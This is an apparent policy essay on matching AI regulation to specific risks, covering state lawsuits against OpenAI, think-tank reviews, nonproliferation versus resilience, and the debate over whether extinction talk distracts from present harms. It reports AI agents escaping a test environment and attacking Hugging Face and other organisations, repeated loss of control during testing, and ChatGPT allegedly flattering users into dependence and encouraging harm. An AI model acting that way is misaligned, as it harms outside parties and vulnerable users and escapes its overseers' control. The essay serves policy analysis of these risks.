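The table below applies these conditions to the five risks, using US agencies as examples. The last column concerns a rule for testing, licensing or banning the most advanced models to prevent loss of control.

| Risk | Instruments that fit | Who would enforce them | What a rule for loss of control would do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biased hiring tools | Civil rights law, audits of hiring results | Equal Employment Opportunity Commission, state agencies | Almost nothing |
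| Chatbots harming minors | Consumer protection law, design rules for young users | State attorneys general, Federal Trade Commission | Little |
| AI-assisted fraud | Stronger identity checks, criminal law | Bank regulators, police | Almost nothing |
| Biological misuse | Screening of laboratory customers, safeguards on models, vaccines | Health and security agencies | Some good, through testing and model security |
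| Loss of control | Secure testing, monitoring, incident reports, power to stop a system | A national technical body | A lot, if it covers internal testing |

Hiring bias fits P2 well, because a rule about advanced models would miss a specialised hiring tool. Civil rights law applies to the tool, and an agency can compare how often it rejects men and women with similar qualifications. The job is still hard, because LawAI notes that researchers have at least 21 mathematical definitions of fairness, many of them incompatible. A regulator who forbids automated screening may also send employers back to human recruiters, who have their own biases.

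Some banks identify telephone customers by their voices, which fraudsters can now clone from short recordings on social media. ITIF, a think tank that opposes the Sanders-Casar ban, recommends in its 2024 review *Picking the Right Policy Solutions for AI Concerns* that financial regulators tell banks not to rely on voice recognition alone. This would help whichever model the fraudsters used, even if nobody caught them. A test for whether a model can escape its developer's control would not measure how useful the model is for fraud.

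Biological misuse is harder for P2, because some instruments work against both this risk and loss of control. If a developer has to test a model for dangerous abilities and protect it from theft, a terrorist is less likely to get its help. But such a rule would not cover the later stages of an attack, when an attacker with good instructions still needs materials and somewhere to work. ITIF therefore recommends that companies offering remote laboratories check who their customers are and what experiments they want to run. LawAI makes a similar case for checks by online marketplaces that sell chemicals and laboratory equipment. These checks would still work if the attacker used an open model that no developer could withdraw.

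Policy has to prevent loss of control, since nobody could collect compensation after a permanent takeover. A rule that applies only once a product is on sale would also come too late. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI puts safeguards on the models it releases but deliberately omits or removes them during experiments and training, which is the stage where the Hugging Face attack began.

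One proposal in Congress would let the Department of Homeland Security slow down or shut off a model in a "loss-of-control scenario". Delangue stopped short of supporting it and called for mandatory public reporting of attacks by AI agents, according to The New York Sun's *Head of Company Hit by Rogue AI Model Backs Consequences for Attacks*. A shutdown power is useful only if officials learn of the problem in time, so monitoring would have to come first. According to the complaint, OpenAI said it learned what its agents had done when Hugging Face told it days later.

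### The lawsuits against OpenAI

States are testing an existing instrument, the lawsuit, on the problem of chatbots and minors. On 14 October 2026, the attorneys general of Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia sued OpenAI in their own state courts. Bernard and Hendrix (2026) report in *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* that the states coordinated, used the same outside lawyers and filed complaints with long identical passages. Florida had sued in June. Texas has also sued, naming OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, according to Law360's *Texas Sues OpenAI, Altman Over ChatGPT Safety Claims*.

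In the October suits, the states mainly accuse OpenAI of making unfounded claims about safety, particularly to parents. They allege that ChatGPT encouraged delusions, gave dangerous medical advice, and assisted or failed to discourage suicide and violence. They also accuse OpenAI of using flattery and imitated emotion to make users dependent, and of collecting children's data without proper consent.

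The choice of charge affects how hard a case is to prove. Parents who sue over a suicide generally have to show that the chatbot caused it. This is difficult because many things affect a teenager's mental health, and heavy use can look like addiction. LawAI observes that the company often holds the only data that could settle the matter. An attorney general who alleges deception generally has to show that the company's claims were likely to mislead people, which is easier than proving what caused a death.

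OpenAI replied that it has built protections for children and will keep improving them, according to Fortune's *States sue OpenAI, saying it gives life to 'cyberhacking agents'* (2026). The company released a version of ChatGPT for teenagers in August, and the incidents in the complaints may all have happened before then. Common Sense Media, a watchdog group, has since said that some of the new protections don't work as intended.

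The states' cases are at an early stage, so they show that states can sue but not that suing protects anyone. The nearest precedent, a settlement Meta agreed to in August, is encouraging for the states. It resolved claims by nearly every state and requires Meta to pay $18 billion and strengthen child-safety measures on Facebook and Instagram. But those measures apply only to Meta, whereas a regulation could also cover its competitors.

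The October suits also accuse OpenAI of creating agents that hacked other companies and lied to users. Iowa brought a separate count over the testing of autonomous agents. On 16 November, California sued over these incidents under its general laws on unfair competition and public nuisance. The state alleges that hundreds of agents attacked Hugging Face over about two and a half days, and that OpenAI has admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. California dismisses talk of "rogue" AI as science fiction and blames the attack on OpenAI, which it says tested dangerous models in a flawed environment without proper oversight.

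These suits complicate P2 because states are using general laws on business conduct against two very different risks, neither of which legislators had in mind when they wrote the laws. One law can cover both because it forbids a kind of behaviour, such as misleading the public, wherever it occurs. The risks would still need different remedies, such as age checks to protect suicidal teenagers and more secure testing environments to contain AI agents.

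Enforcing general laws also depends on what investigators can find out. According to CyberScoop's *California sues OpenAI over AI agents’ summer hacking spree* (2026), the state, which is suing the company, alleges that OpenAI answered its subpoenas with public information, blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen messages. *Media Monitor* reports that MIT Technology Review found that existing AI laws don't let governments demand information about anything short of a catastrophe, so officials have to use investigative powers from other laws or sue.

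### Two attempts at systematic matching

State legislators introduced more than 1,200 AI bills in 2025 and enacted almost 150. LawAI wrote its primer to help them decide why, how and where to intervene. The primer lists six kinds of harm as reasons to intervene: misinformation, bias, loss of privacy, economic harm from automation, security threats and psychological harm. It gives seven considerations for choosing how to intervene, including whether to prevent a harm or respond to it, whether a measure concentrates power, and whether anyone can enforce it. It also identifies seven kinds of actor that a measure could target: chip makers, cloud providers, data suppliers, model developers, companies that deploy applications, platforms such as online marketplaces, and end users.

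Rules at the start of this chain tend to be blunt, because a chip maker can't tell whether a customer will run a climate model or a cyberattack. Rules near the end can be more precise, but someone has to monitor a huge number of uses. LawAI therefore suggests acting early against harms that are easy to recognise in any context, such as the production of child sexual abuse material, and late against harms that depend on context, such as misleading content that might be satire.

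LawAI also borrows from liability law the principle that responsibility should fall on the *least-cost avoider*, the party who can prevent the harm most cheaply. It can be hard to tell who that is. Suppose a chatbot gives false medical information and a user relies on it. The developer could have trained the model to be more cautious, the company running the application could have added a warning, and the user could have checked. LawAI accepts that reasonable people will disagree about which of these precautions would have been cheapest.

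LawAI's primer doesn't recommend particular policies, but it concludes that legislators will probably need many AI laws. It contrasts Colorado's AI Act, which concerns biased decisions, with California's law on catastrophic risks from frontier models. Journalists call both landmark AI legislation, although they have almost nothing in common. However, loss of control has no heading of its own among the primer's six harms. The section on security threats mainly covers people who attack or misuse AI systems, so a legislator working through the list might not consider the risk of a developer's own agents escaping.

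In a more opinionated review, ITIF described 28 concerns, considered whether each is unique to AI, and recommended a response to each. It favoured AI-specific regulation for 4 concerns, general regulation for 6, measures such as research funding and technical standards for 13, and no new policy for 5. Technology companies are among ITIF's funders, which is a good reason to compare its preference for light regulation with what has happened since.

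ITIF saw no need for new policy on five concerns, including unhealthy attachments to AI companions. There was little research on who used companions and why, and ITIF warned that hasty rules could prevent unforeseen benefits. Since then, families have sued over teenage suicides, and at least ten states have sued OpenAI. If the allegations are even partly true, ITIF underestimated the problem. But the states are relying mostly on old consumer protection laws, which fits ITIF's general view that existing law can handle many AI harms.

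ITIF called the existential risks of superintelligence "hypothetical" and unprovable, compared them to the risk of hostile extraterrestrials, and proposed an institute to work out how to recognise a superintelligent system. The incidents of 2026 show that AI agents far short of superintelligence can escape a test and attack outsiders, though they don't prove that superintelligence would be dangerous. Anthropic and Google have also confirmed that their models broke into other organisations' systems, according to *Media Monitor*. The review has no separate entry for this problem. Its entry on cyberattacks recommends a federal centre to build AI tools for defenders, which would not change how developers run their tests.

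ITIF also wanted Congress to have the government's AI Safety Institute set up national databases of AI incidents and vulnerabilities. That proposal looks better now than it did in 2024. If reporting had been mandatory, such a database could have recorded the May attacks on the wiki and RubyGems before the July attack on Hugging Face.

No event has yet shown whether ITIF was right about biological weapons. It compared a chatbot's help to a step over a kerb, and cited a congressional commission's finding in 2024 that language models did not significantly increase the risk. The commission was assessing much weaker models than today's. Stricter checks on laboratories would be worthwhile even if its finding no longer holds.

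ITIF and LawAI both work problem by problem, but they weigh the problems differently. ITIF gives most weight to whether a concern is new and whether the evidence supports it. LawAI considers prevention more valuable when harm is irreversible. LawAI's reasoning would probably justify a stronger response to loss of control than an institute to study it. Matching each instrument to a problem doesn't determine how much effort an unlikely disaster deserves.

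### Gaps, expertise and speed

Critics of problem-specific regulation doubt that existing agencies can carry it out. Some products fall under more than one agency's remit. LawAI gives the example of a health chatbot that answers questions about both medicine and insurance, whose developer may face conflicting duties. Other products may fall outside every agency's remit.

General laws can fill some of these gaps, as California is trying to do. The state's AB 316 also prevents defendants from avoiding responsibility by arguing that an AI agent acted autonomously. But laws like these mostly apply after harm has occurred. That is acceptable for misleading advertising but too late for a pandemic, so the gravest risks need an agency with clear responsibility for acting before harm occurs.

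Many agencies also lack technical staff. Alexander Pascal, who runs Harvard's Berkman Klein Center and worked on AI policy in the Biden administration, thinks people exaggerate this problem. He told Farrar (2026), in an interview for *Harvard Expert*, that policymakers don't need a deep technical understanding of AI to regulate it, because they understand people and what matters to them.

For hiring tools or medical diagnosis, a regulator can set a maximum error rate and check the results without examining the model. This approach seems less suited to loss of control. CyberScoop reports that METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, has told Congress that many leading companies rely mainly on other AI systems to watch the models they test, or on written instructions to restrain them. Specialists would have to judge whether that is safe.

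A shared technical body could test models and advise all agencies, so not every agency needs its own specialists. Britain and the United States already have government institutes that evaluate advanced AI. Sector regulators would still need to know enough to ask for help and act on the advice. ITIF recommends training them, as Britain has done.

A related objection is that dozens of regulators may oversee the same model. Nine state courts are already set to consider many of the same claims against OpenAI. Each could rule differently on what ChatGPT must do, and companies that build products on one model would have to follow every ruling.

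It is best to place some duties on the developer, since safeguards on a model can reduce several risks at once. One agency could require secure testing, protection against theft and prompt incident reports, and share the results with the agencies that oversee banks, hospitals and employers. Regulation would then no longer be purely problem-specific. Lobbyists would also have a single agency to target, although sector regulators can grow too close to their industries as well.

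Finally, rules take time. Colorado passed its AI Act in May 2024, then delayed it until at least June 2026. Pascal describes the underlying problem as the *Collingridge dilemma*, in which nobody knows how to regulate a technology early on, and by the time they know, it is too late to change much. He concludes from the experience of social media that governments should act on AI before they have perfect rules.

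Separate rules let an agency with existing powers act before Congress agrees on the whole of AI policy. A new licensing system for frontier models would need definitions, staff and procedures before it could start. But even an existing agency could take months to act, which may be too slow if an AI system spreads within hours. To respond that quickly, a government would need emergency powers already in place. LawAI notes that cloud companies can cut off a customer's computing power immediately, much as a bank freezes an account, but warns that officials could abuse the same power against companies the governing party dislikes.

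## How planning for one scenario can go wrong

According to the first part of P3, policymakers who plan around one scenario choose the wrong tools. Even people who expect superintelligence can make this mistake. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, by MacAskill and Moorhouse, reports that many of them think everything depends on alignment, the work of making AI pursue the goals people intend. In their view, either alignment fails and AI permanently disempowers humanity, or it succeeds and people use AI to solve their other problems. Anyone who plans on that basis has little reason to guard against dictatorship, although a dictator would benefit enormously from a superintelligence that obeyed orders.

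Other critics argue that policies designed for the worst case weaken society's other defences, give governments too much power, lose public support when forecasts turn out to be wrong, and serve the interests of AI companies.

### Nonproliferation and resilience

The best-known argument that the remedies conflict is *AI as Normal Technology*, a 2025 essay by Narayanan and Kapoor for the Knight First Amendment Institute. They expected AI to transform the economy over decades, because researchers invent new methods faster than companies turn them into products, and much faster than organisations learn to use those products. They considered the usual idea of superintelligence incoherent. They also expected people to stay in control of AI and the greatest dangers to come from what some people do with it.

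If uncontrollable superintelligence is near, governments have a good reason for *nonproliferation*, which means limiting how many actors can obtain powerful AI. Fewer developers means fewer chances for one to lose control. If AI is a normal technology, the same policy mostly gives a few companies more power and makes everyone else depend on them. Suppose a government licensed only three developers. Hospitals, banks and power companies would all use the same three models, and an attacker who found a flaw in one could exploit it in thousands of places. Narayanan and Kapoor recommended resilience, partly by making AI widely available. They admitted that this policy has the opposite weakness, because spreading open models could lead to a superintelligence that nobody controls.

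A government has to choose a policy before it knows which scenario will happen. The table uses invented figures to show the harm from each choice.

| Policy | AI stays controllable | Uncontrollable superintelligence arrives |
|---|---|---|
| Restrict access | 30 | 40 |
| Spread access and build defences | 10 | 100 |

Let p be the chance that uncontrollable superintelligence arrives. The expected harm is 30 + 10p with restricted access and 10 + 90p with wide access. These are equal when p = 0.25, so the government should restrict access only if it puts the chance above one in four. But if the harms in the last column are 100 times greater, at 4,000 and 10,000, restriction is better once p exceeds about 0.33%, or one in 300. Anyone who accepts Q1 (that one outcome is far worse than the others) may therefore favour nonproliferation even if they think superintelligence is unlikely.

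Narayanan and Kapoor reject this kind of calculation because nobody has a sound way to estimate p. An insurer can use records of past car crashes, and a poker player can work out the odds from the rules, but there are no past AI takeovers to count and no precise model of how one would happen. They also argue that a liberal state should not restrict people's freedom based on controversial beliefs that reasonable people can reject.

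The AI Futures Project, the forecasting group that wrote the scenario *AI 2027*, replied in *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* that uncertainty about a danger is no reason to act as if it were absent. Forecasters disagree about nuclear war too. On the forecasting site Metaculus, a quarter put the chance of one before 2050 at 16% or less, and a quarter put it at 40% or more. No one has a precise model of how AI might erode social trust either, yet Narayanan and Kapoor take that harm seriously. The reply shows that policymakers who decline to estimate p are still acting on a judgement about it. But it doesn't establish what p is, and in the harsher version of the example, a range of 0.1% to 10% would justify either policy.

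The AI Futures Project also disputed the slow timetable. Much of the 2025 essay's evidence came from cautious institutions, such as hospitals and criminal courts, which often rely on decades-old statistical methods. The group answered that the most eager users determine how quickly AI is adopted. It cited a study in which 76% of doctors used ChatGPT for clinical decisions, mostly without going through the institutions they work for. And if AI companies use their own systems to speed up their research, slow adoption in hospitals won't hold that research back.

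On nonproliferation, the AI Futures Project doubted that wide access helps a government respond to surprises. A government could more easily tighten sanctions on terrorists after an attack if it had to deal with a few large banks rather than thousands of cryptocurrencies. The group also denied wanting to ban open models while leaving big companies alone. It prefers rules for those companies and treaties between countries, which it expects to reduce both the concentration of power and the risk of losing control. Such rules would remove much of the conflict, but they wouldn't resolve the worry in Schneier on Security that large companies can afford expensive rules and start-ups can't.

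In *The Big Question Lurking Beneath the AI Debate* (2026), the journalist Derek Thompson agreed with the 2025 argument that AI has affected jobs slowly, but thought its risks could justify extraordinary government action. In their reply, *Do AI risks require extraordinary government intervention*, another essay for the Knight Institute, Kapoor and Narayanan explained that slow adoption doesn't protect against misuse, because a criminal doesn't have to wait for an organisation to change its habits.

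The essay's main objection to nonproliferation is that governments can't enforce it for long. Nuclear weapons require enriched uranium, which is hard to get, but the main techniques for building AI are well known, and open models trail the best closed ones by only months. If restrictions gain a few months, governments should use that time to strengthen their defences. A country that relied on restrictions alone would be unprotected once somebody found a cheap way to train a dangerous model.

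Kapoor and Narayanan's best evidence comes from computer security. For years, automated tools have found software flaws on a scale no human could match. Anyone can download these tools, including attackers, but they have helped defenders more, partly because the owners of a system can test it more thoroughly than outsiders can. Kapoor and Narayanan acknowledge that the internet was less secure in its early days, when 15-year-olds could knock leading shopping sites offline, and that many schools, hospitals and power grids are still poorly defended. The precedent is also weaker for biology. A software company can send out a repair overnight, but a new vaccine takes far longer, and some future weapons may have no good defence.

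Helen Toner, a former member of OpenAI's board, suggests a way to combine the two policies in *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*. Training the best model keeps getting more expensive, but matching any given level of ability quickly gets cheaper. A task that needs a world-class computing cluster today may run on a laptop with a good gaming chip a couple of years later. Toner compares this to a world in which a bomb requires less uranium every year, until inspectors have to watch everyone who owns a large enough plot of land. A permanent effort to keep dangerous abilities from terrorists would therefore become more invasive and less effective over time.

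A temporary effort is more promising. Toner calls the period between the first sign of a dangerous ability and its wide availability an *adaptation buffer*. Companies can lengthen it by keeping new models private for a while, and defenders can learn from early tests what to prepare for. They could then screen DNA orders, stockpile protective equipment or repair the software that runs power stations. Toner warns that if AI advances very fast, the buffer may be too short to prevent catastrophe.

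Toner applies this argument only to misuse. People who fear loss of control are concerned with the most advanced models. Training those may take hundreds of thousands of advanced chips, so governments have a better chance of limiting who can train them. Toner also doubts that societies can adapt to machines smarter than people the way they have adapted to dangerous tools.

Resilience may still help with loss of control. According to *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (2026), better security can keep an incident from growing beyond recovery, and supplies of food and water can help people survive if the government has to shut down critical infrastructure to contain an AI system. These supplies also make an emergency shutdown more practical, because a government might hesitate too long if switching off a network would cut off a city's food.

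Narayanan and Kapoor's position has moved closer to a mixture of approaches. In 2025, they told policymakers to reject nonproliferation, and they dismissed scenarios of very sudden progress. In November 2026, Kapoor and colleagues wrote that they take seriously the prospect of AI automating AI research, and they plan regular tests for early warning of it. They still expect highly capable models to be widely available, so they want defences that go beyond alignment and nonproliferation. But a portfolio of defences can include both delaying the release of a dangerous model and improving hospital security. Kapoor and Narayanan had already accepted in May that testing before release could give defenders time, and they called controls on chip exports a modest measure.

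The two camps had agreed on some points a year earlier in a joint essay for the magazine Asterisk, *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology*. Kapoor and the other authors supported transparency from developers, independent audits, and limits on letting AI control critical systems on its own. They also wanted to prevent AI systems from improving themselves without monitoring.

The remedies therefore conflict only in some cases. A permanent ban on open models would concentrate power and deprive defenders of tools, and it would probably fail as the models became cheaper to build. Protecting a laboratory from theft does little to concentrate power or deprive defenders of tools. Planning for one scenario leads to the wrong remedy mainly when policymakers try to restrict an ability indefinitely without preparing for its spread.

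### Sweeping control

Milton Mueller, who directs the Internet Governance Project, argues that fear of superintelligence could lead governments to take too much power. Mueller's target is *artificial general intelligence* (AGI), meaning a machine with the broad mental abilities of a human. The Internet Governance Project announced an early version of the argument in *Did AGI write this paper* (2024), and the *Journal of Cyber Policy* published the article as *Artificial General Intelligence* (2025). It can be set out in five steps:

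1. The idea of a machine with unlimited general intelligence is a fallacy.
2. People who fear AGI attribute human qualities, such as a will of its own, to a machine.
3. They also assume that superior intelligence would make a machine all-powerful.
4. The resulting myth diverts attention from the problems AI actually causes.
5. The myth also invites sweeping and possibly authoritarian control.

Mueller may well be right that no machine will have unlimited intelligence, but a machine could do enormous damage if it were merely very good at hacking, persuasion and copying itself. The AI Futures Project illustrates this with a satirical paper arguing that no machine can be larger than a human because length, weight and volume can all give different answers, even though a jumbo jet is larger than a person. The vagueness of "superintelligence" does matter when lawmakers have to define it, so Mueller's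 objection is stronger against laws about superintelligence than against warnings about it.

The charge of anthropomorphism depends most on the claim that AI lacks autonomy, and the incidents of 2026 weaken that claim. OpenAI's agents had a task and found a harmful way to pursue it, which was to attack Hugging Face. They didn't need to hate people or want to survive to do this. Mueller's defenders could reply that people set the task and built the faulty test environment, much as California argues in its lawsuit. That is a good reason to hold OpenAI responsible, but it doesn't show that AI acts only as people direct it.

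The argument about omnipotence depends only partly on autonomy. Even a fully autonomous AI system would need chips, electricity and, for now, people to maintain them. The incidents of 2026 don't refute this, because the agents broke into computers, not factories or power stations. But an AI system wouldn't have to seize power that people had already given it. The AI Futures Project expects AI companies, governments and armed forces to be among the most important users, and notes that the US Defense Department signed $800 million in contracts with four AI companies in 2025.

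The distraction claim is that focusing on one catastrophic scenario diverts attention from specific problems. It needs evidence about what the public and legislators do, whatever AI turns out to be.

The warning about authoritarian control would also apply if AI were autonomous. If anything, a real danger would make it more serious, because frightened people accept more restrictions. Toner notes that some members of the AI safety movement have argued for totalitarian surveillance as a long-term answer to dangerous technology. Kapoor and Narayanan give precedents from the 1990s. After the Oklahoma City bombing in 1995, Senator Dianne Feinstein introduced a bill whose first draft would have made it a crime to distribute bomb-making information on the internet. Legislators later narrowed it to people who knowingly helped a crime. The US government also restricted exports of encryption software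 and opened a criminal investigation into a programmer who had released some. The courts and the executive branch eventually rolled back the export restrictions, and encryption later made online banking possible.

These cases show that governments overreact to new technology and that democracies can correct the mistake. Kapoor and Narayanan fear that AI controls would be harder to reverse. If restricting chips failed, officials might restrict open models, then require approval for every release, and then limit where researchers could travel. Kapoor and Narayanan reasonably ask anyone who wants such controls to specify where they would stop.

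They also give three signs that an intervention is extraordinary: it acts on anticipated harm, it restricts people who aren't directly responsible for the harm, and it bypasses the normal process of government. These signs count more heavily against controls on misuse than against rules for loss of control, because a developer is only indirectly responsible when a terrorist misuses its model but directly responsible when its own agents escape from a test. Since July 2026, the harm from such escapes is also no longer merely anticipated. A law requiring secure testing, if Congress passed it in the usual way, wouldn't strongly show any of the three signs, though a ban on superintelligence would still act on anticipated harm.

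Governments can also overreach for reasons that have little to do with fear of an AI takeover. Kapoor and Narayanan cite the US government's designation of Anthropic as a supply-chain risk as a worrying example of state control. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic asks the full appeals court to rehear its Pentagon case* (2026), that dispute began when Anthropic sought assurances that the government would not use its models for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans.

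Neglecting the danger may also lead to overreach. Kapoor and Narayanan warn that if policymakers don't invest in resilience, events may force them into harsher and less effective measures. A government that had prepared for a cyberattack would have less reason to respond to one by shutting down every model.

Sector rules can be justified even if Mueller is wrong about all three fallacies. Banks should stop relying on voice recognition whether or not a superintelligence is coming. But if he is wrong, sector rules aren't enough, because bank and hospital regulators don't oversee developers' tests.

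In a June 2026 review for Jotwell, the legal scholar Paul Ohm draws on Narayanan and Kapoor's work to argue that early laws against superintelligence would have the wrong targets, just as people at the start of the Industrial Revolution could not usefully have planned for electricity. Ohm thinks those who expect AI to break with all past technology should have to prove it. In reply, the AI Futures Project points to problems that grew because earlier generations waited, such as climate change and antibiotic resistance. The electricity comparison is a persuasive argument against detailed technical rules for machines that nobody has built, but a much weaker one against a duty to report accidents, since the reports would help regulators find the right targets.

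### Failed forecasts

Planning around one scenario can also fail politically. If a government justifies a law by forecasting a catastrophe by a certain date, and the date passes without one, voters may not believe the next warning. Hinton once predicted that AI would soon outperform radiologists and said hospitals should stop training them. Hospitals still need radiologists, as Prospect pointed out in a June 2025 article. Critics can use that failed prediction to cast doubt on Hinton's warnings about AI takeover.

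The damage may be limited, since journalists and politicians still seek out Hinton's views. The damage may be worse for a law than for a person, because opponents can ask a legislature to repeal it once its justification looks foolish. The AI Futures Project took a similar chance by putting a year in the title of *AI 2027*. In its reply to Narayanan and Kapoor, it gave a range of 2 to 10 years for AI to begin rapidly improving itself, but readers are more likely to remember the title.

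People also change their minds on weak evidence. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor describe a surge of interest in their essay after OpenAI released GPT-5 in 2025, apparently because some readers found the model disappointing. They thought this was strange, since one product is weak evidence about the long-term course of AI. The same is true when a striking new model makes people more afraid.

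A missed date is a reason to trust a forecaster's next date less, but it doesn't show that the danger is imaginary. The AI Futures Project recalls an article from 3 March 2020 in which the economist Tyler Cowen described two attitudes to the new coronavirus. One group extrapolated the rapid growth in cases and correctly expected a pandemic. The other reasoned that the world seldom changes so quickly, and thought the worst outcomes unlikely even if they couldn't explain why. The AI Futures Project concedes that some other scares came to nothing, such as the one over Halley's Comet in 1910, so the pandemic shows only that a danger can be real before the evidence is complete.

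Sceptics risk their credibility too. A regulator who relied on Brookings's July 2025 assurance that there was still plenty of time would have been as badly prepared as one who relied on a premature warning.

A scenario can lose credibility because of the events it describes as well as its date. Michael Nielsen, a scientist who writes about technology, argues in *ASI existential risk* (2025) that many people find a rogue superintelligence implausible and therefore dismiss existential risk. He considers this a mistake because he sees the fundamental danger as the power that superintelligence would give to anyone or anything that used it, including the power to create new weapons cheaply. An advocate who talks only about rogue superintelligence may lose listeners who would have taken the danger from such weapons seriously.

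But advocates can also lose trust by hiding the scenario they fear. Toner suspects that some supporters of nonproliferation talk about terrorists because terrorism sounds more respectable than AI takeover. Listeners then judge nonproliferation as a permanent defence against terrorists, and by that standard it is invasive and ineffective. When Toner questions these supporters, they often turn out to want only a short delay in the spread of the most advanced models, and they would be more convincing if they explained that.

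Lawmakers can avoid part of the problem by tying a rule to a measurable event instead of a year. A law could require stronger security once a model passes a test of its ability to do AI research, whether that happens in 2027 or 2040. Such a rule would depend on a good test, which developers may learn to game, but it would not lose credibility just because a predicted date passed.

### Who benefits

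Some critics suspect that talk of extinction suits AI companies because it makes their products seem impressive and may keep legislators too busy with future superintelligence to regulate today's products. *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security* (2025) argues more specifically that AI developers have taken over the decision about how much risk from AI is acceptable, because legislatures and the public haven't made it. It adds that developers compare AI to nuclear technology, yet depart from the long-established practice of having others set the limits.

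The charge fits some people better than others. A company that warns of extinction and then sets its own safety limits gains attention and keeps its freedom. But Scholz and Cerón Uribe, who work for Google DeepMind and OpenAI, support a ban that would stop some of their employers' most ambitious work. It is hard to see how that would benefit the companies, even if it promotes the idea that AI is powerful.

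The preference for existing sector rules also suits companies, particularly those that want no new law. The G20 principles that favour such rules grew out of a US proposal for lighter regulation, and ITIF, which recommends few AI-specific rules, receives money from technology companies. Kapoor and Narayanan say an advantage of resilience is that it "does not impose costs on AI companies". But taxpayers and hospitals would pay most of the cost of the vaccines and the safer hospital computers. LawAI's least-cost avoider principle suggests that a developer should pay if it could have prevented the same harm more cheaply.

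Kapoor and Narayanan reply that restrictions on developers burden companies for crimes that other people commit. They add that governments find such restrictions tempting partly because it feels right to make AI companies bear the cost. Ohm agrees with much of their work but thinks they rely too heavily on resilience. Ohm wants them to pay more attention to the few investors and companies that stand to profit from AI, and to how the power of those investors and companies will make harmful uses hard to prevent.

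AI companies don't all have the same interests either. If governments restrict open models, a company that sells access to a leading closed model may gain, while a company that releases open models loses. Researchers have interests too. In the essay announcing their new research organisation, which will study resilience, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan called resilience the most neglected defence. The AI Futures Project would attract less attention if people stopped expecting rapid change.

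Motives don't settle who is right. A locksmith who says a lock is weak would like to sell a better one, but the customer can check by trying to pick the old one. Motives matter more when outsiders can't check a claim, as when only a company holds the records of its safety tests. A government then has good reason to demand the records or send its own testers, whether the company is warning of extinction or promising that its chatbot is safe for children.

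## Does talk of extinction crowd out present harms?

The second half of P3 is that policymakers who plan around one scenario neglect other problems. The distraction claim is broader because it covers public debate and research as well as policy. People argued about it for some time before anyone ran an experiment to test it.

### The claim in 2023

The claim that talk of extinction distracts from present harms spread in mid-2023, soon after the one-sentence statement on extinction. *Nature*'s editors urged people to "stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today", a line later quoted in the reply *Big bang, low bar*. They argued that fear of powerful AI encourages countries to race for it, which benefits technology companies and weakens calls for regulation. They also argued that this fear lets a small group of executives and technologists dominate the debate.

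Timnit Gebru, an AI researcher, called the extinction warnings a diversion by people who were investing heavily in AI. Frederike Kaltheuner of Human Rights Watch wanted to concentrate on known problems such as misinformation, biased data and the loss of privacy. *How could the United Nations Global Digital Compact prevent cultural imposition* reports that a UK House of Lords committee later called apocalyptic fears exaggerated and said they must not distract policymakers, although the committee could not rule out a catastrophe. The article also argues that neither side of this debate pays enough attention to the global South.

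*Humanity in the Age of AI* (2025) restated the claim more recently, arguing that governments should put job losses, bias and concentrated computing power first because none of the developments that an AI catastrophe requires had happened. The break-ins by AI agents in 2026 make that reason harder to defend. The argument is also partly about how big the danger is. If extinction is likely, shifting attention to it is a sensible priority rather than a distraction, so evidence that attention shifted can't settle whether it should have.

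### The argument in premises

In *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*, Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025) formalised the claim, made in newspapers, that talk of extinction distracts from the harms AI causes today. The first premise is that such talk has four effects: it increases hype and investment, lets executives dominate policy debates while advocating self-regulation, lets companies frame risk as a matter for the future, and shifts political leaders' attention to future technology. The second premise is that if it has these effects, it distracts from present harms. They asked the same three questions about each effect.

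| Alleged effect | Does it exist? | Does extinction talk cause it? | Would it distract? |
|---|---|---|---|
| More hype and investment | Yes, funding for generative AI grew nearly eightfold from its 2022 level | No evidence; ChatGPT is a simpler explanation | Not necessarily, since money can support work on both kinds of risk |
| Executives dominate the debate | Partly; academics, politicians and others are prominent too | Probably not; they already had power and money | It could |
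| Companies frame risk as a future matter | Limited evidence | Doubtful | Somewhat, if they also play down current harms |
| Political leaders turn to future technology | Recent laws suggest not | The evidence points the other way | In principle |

They also rejected the second premise as a general rule, because attention is not always zero-sum, but accepted that some trade-offs exist. For example, cleaning biased material out of training data may do nothing to prevent a takeover. Overall, they found the distraction argument "largely unsupported".

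One of the authors, Risto Uuk, works at the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on extreme AI risks and published the 2023 letter calling for a six-month pause in AI development. His affiliation is a reason to check their argument, particularly where they rely on a lack of evidence. Few people had looked for evidence that extinction talk causes any of the four effects, so the lack of it is only weak evidence that it doesn't cause them.

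Their reply about executives is convincing. They point out that tobacco and energy companies dominated policy debates by playing risks down, so companies don't need a story about extinction to gain influence. Recent evidence also supports this. McQue (2026) reports in *How Google is drafting AI chatbot laws around the country* that technology companies are trying to write state chatbot safety rules, which concern present harms, in ways that exempt some of their key products.

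Later events have weakened their reply about political leaders. It relied partly on decisions by California's governor, Gavin Newsom, who in 2024 signed several bills on deepfakes and similar problems but vetoed one on catastrophic risks from the largest models. California has since passed a law on catastrophic risks, and New York and Illinois have their own. Legislators evidently do address future dangers, though they may not have neglected present ones to do so.

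The argument also leaves out some ways distraction could happen. A foundation might move a grant from research on bias to research on loss of control, or an agency might reassign its only two machine-learning experts. Neither would require hype or dominant executives, so refuting all four effects would not refute the distraction claim.

### Three experiments

Hoes and Gilardi (2025) tested the claim on individuals in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*. They ran three online experiments in 2024 with 10,800 participants: 3,000 Americans in February, 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons in May, and 4,800 Americans in June. They balanced each sample by gender and political ideology, and nobody took part twice.

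One group of participants read five headlines, with opening lines, about AI as a threat to human existence. Another group read about immediate harms such as bias and misinformation, and a third read about AI's benefits. A control group read nothing. To keep the prose similar across groups, the researchers had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the style of the *New York Times*.

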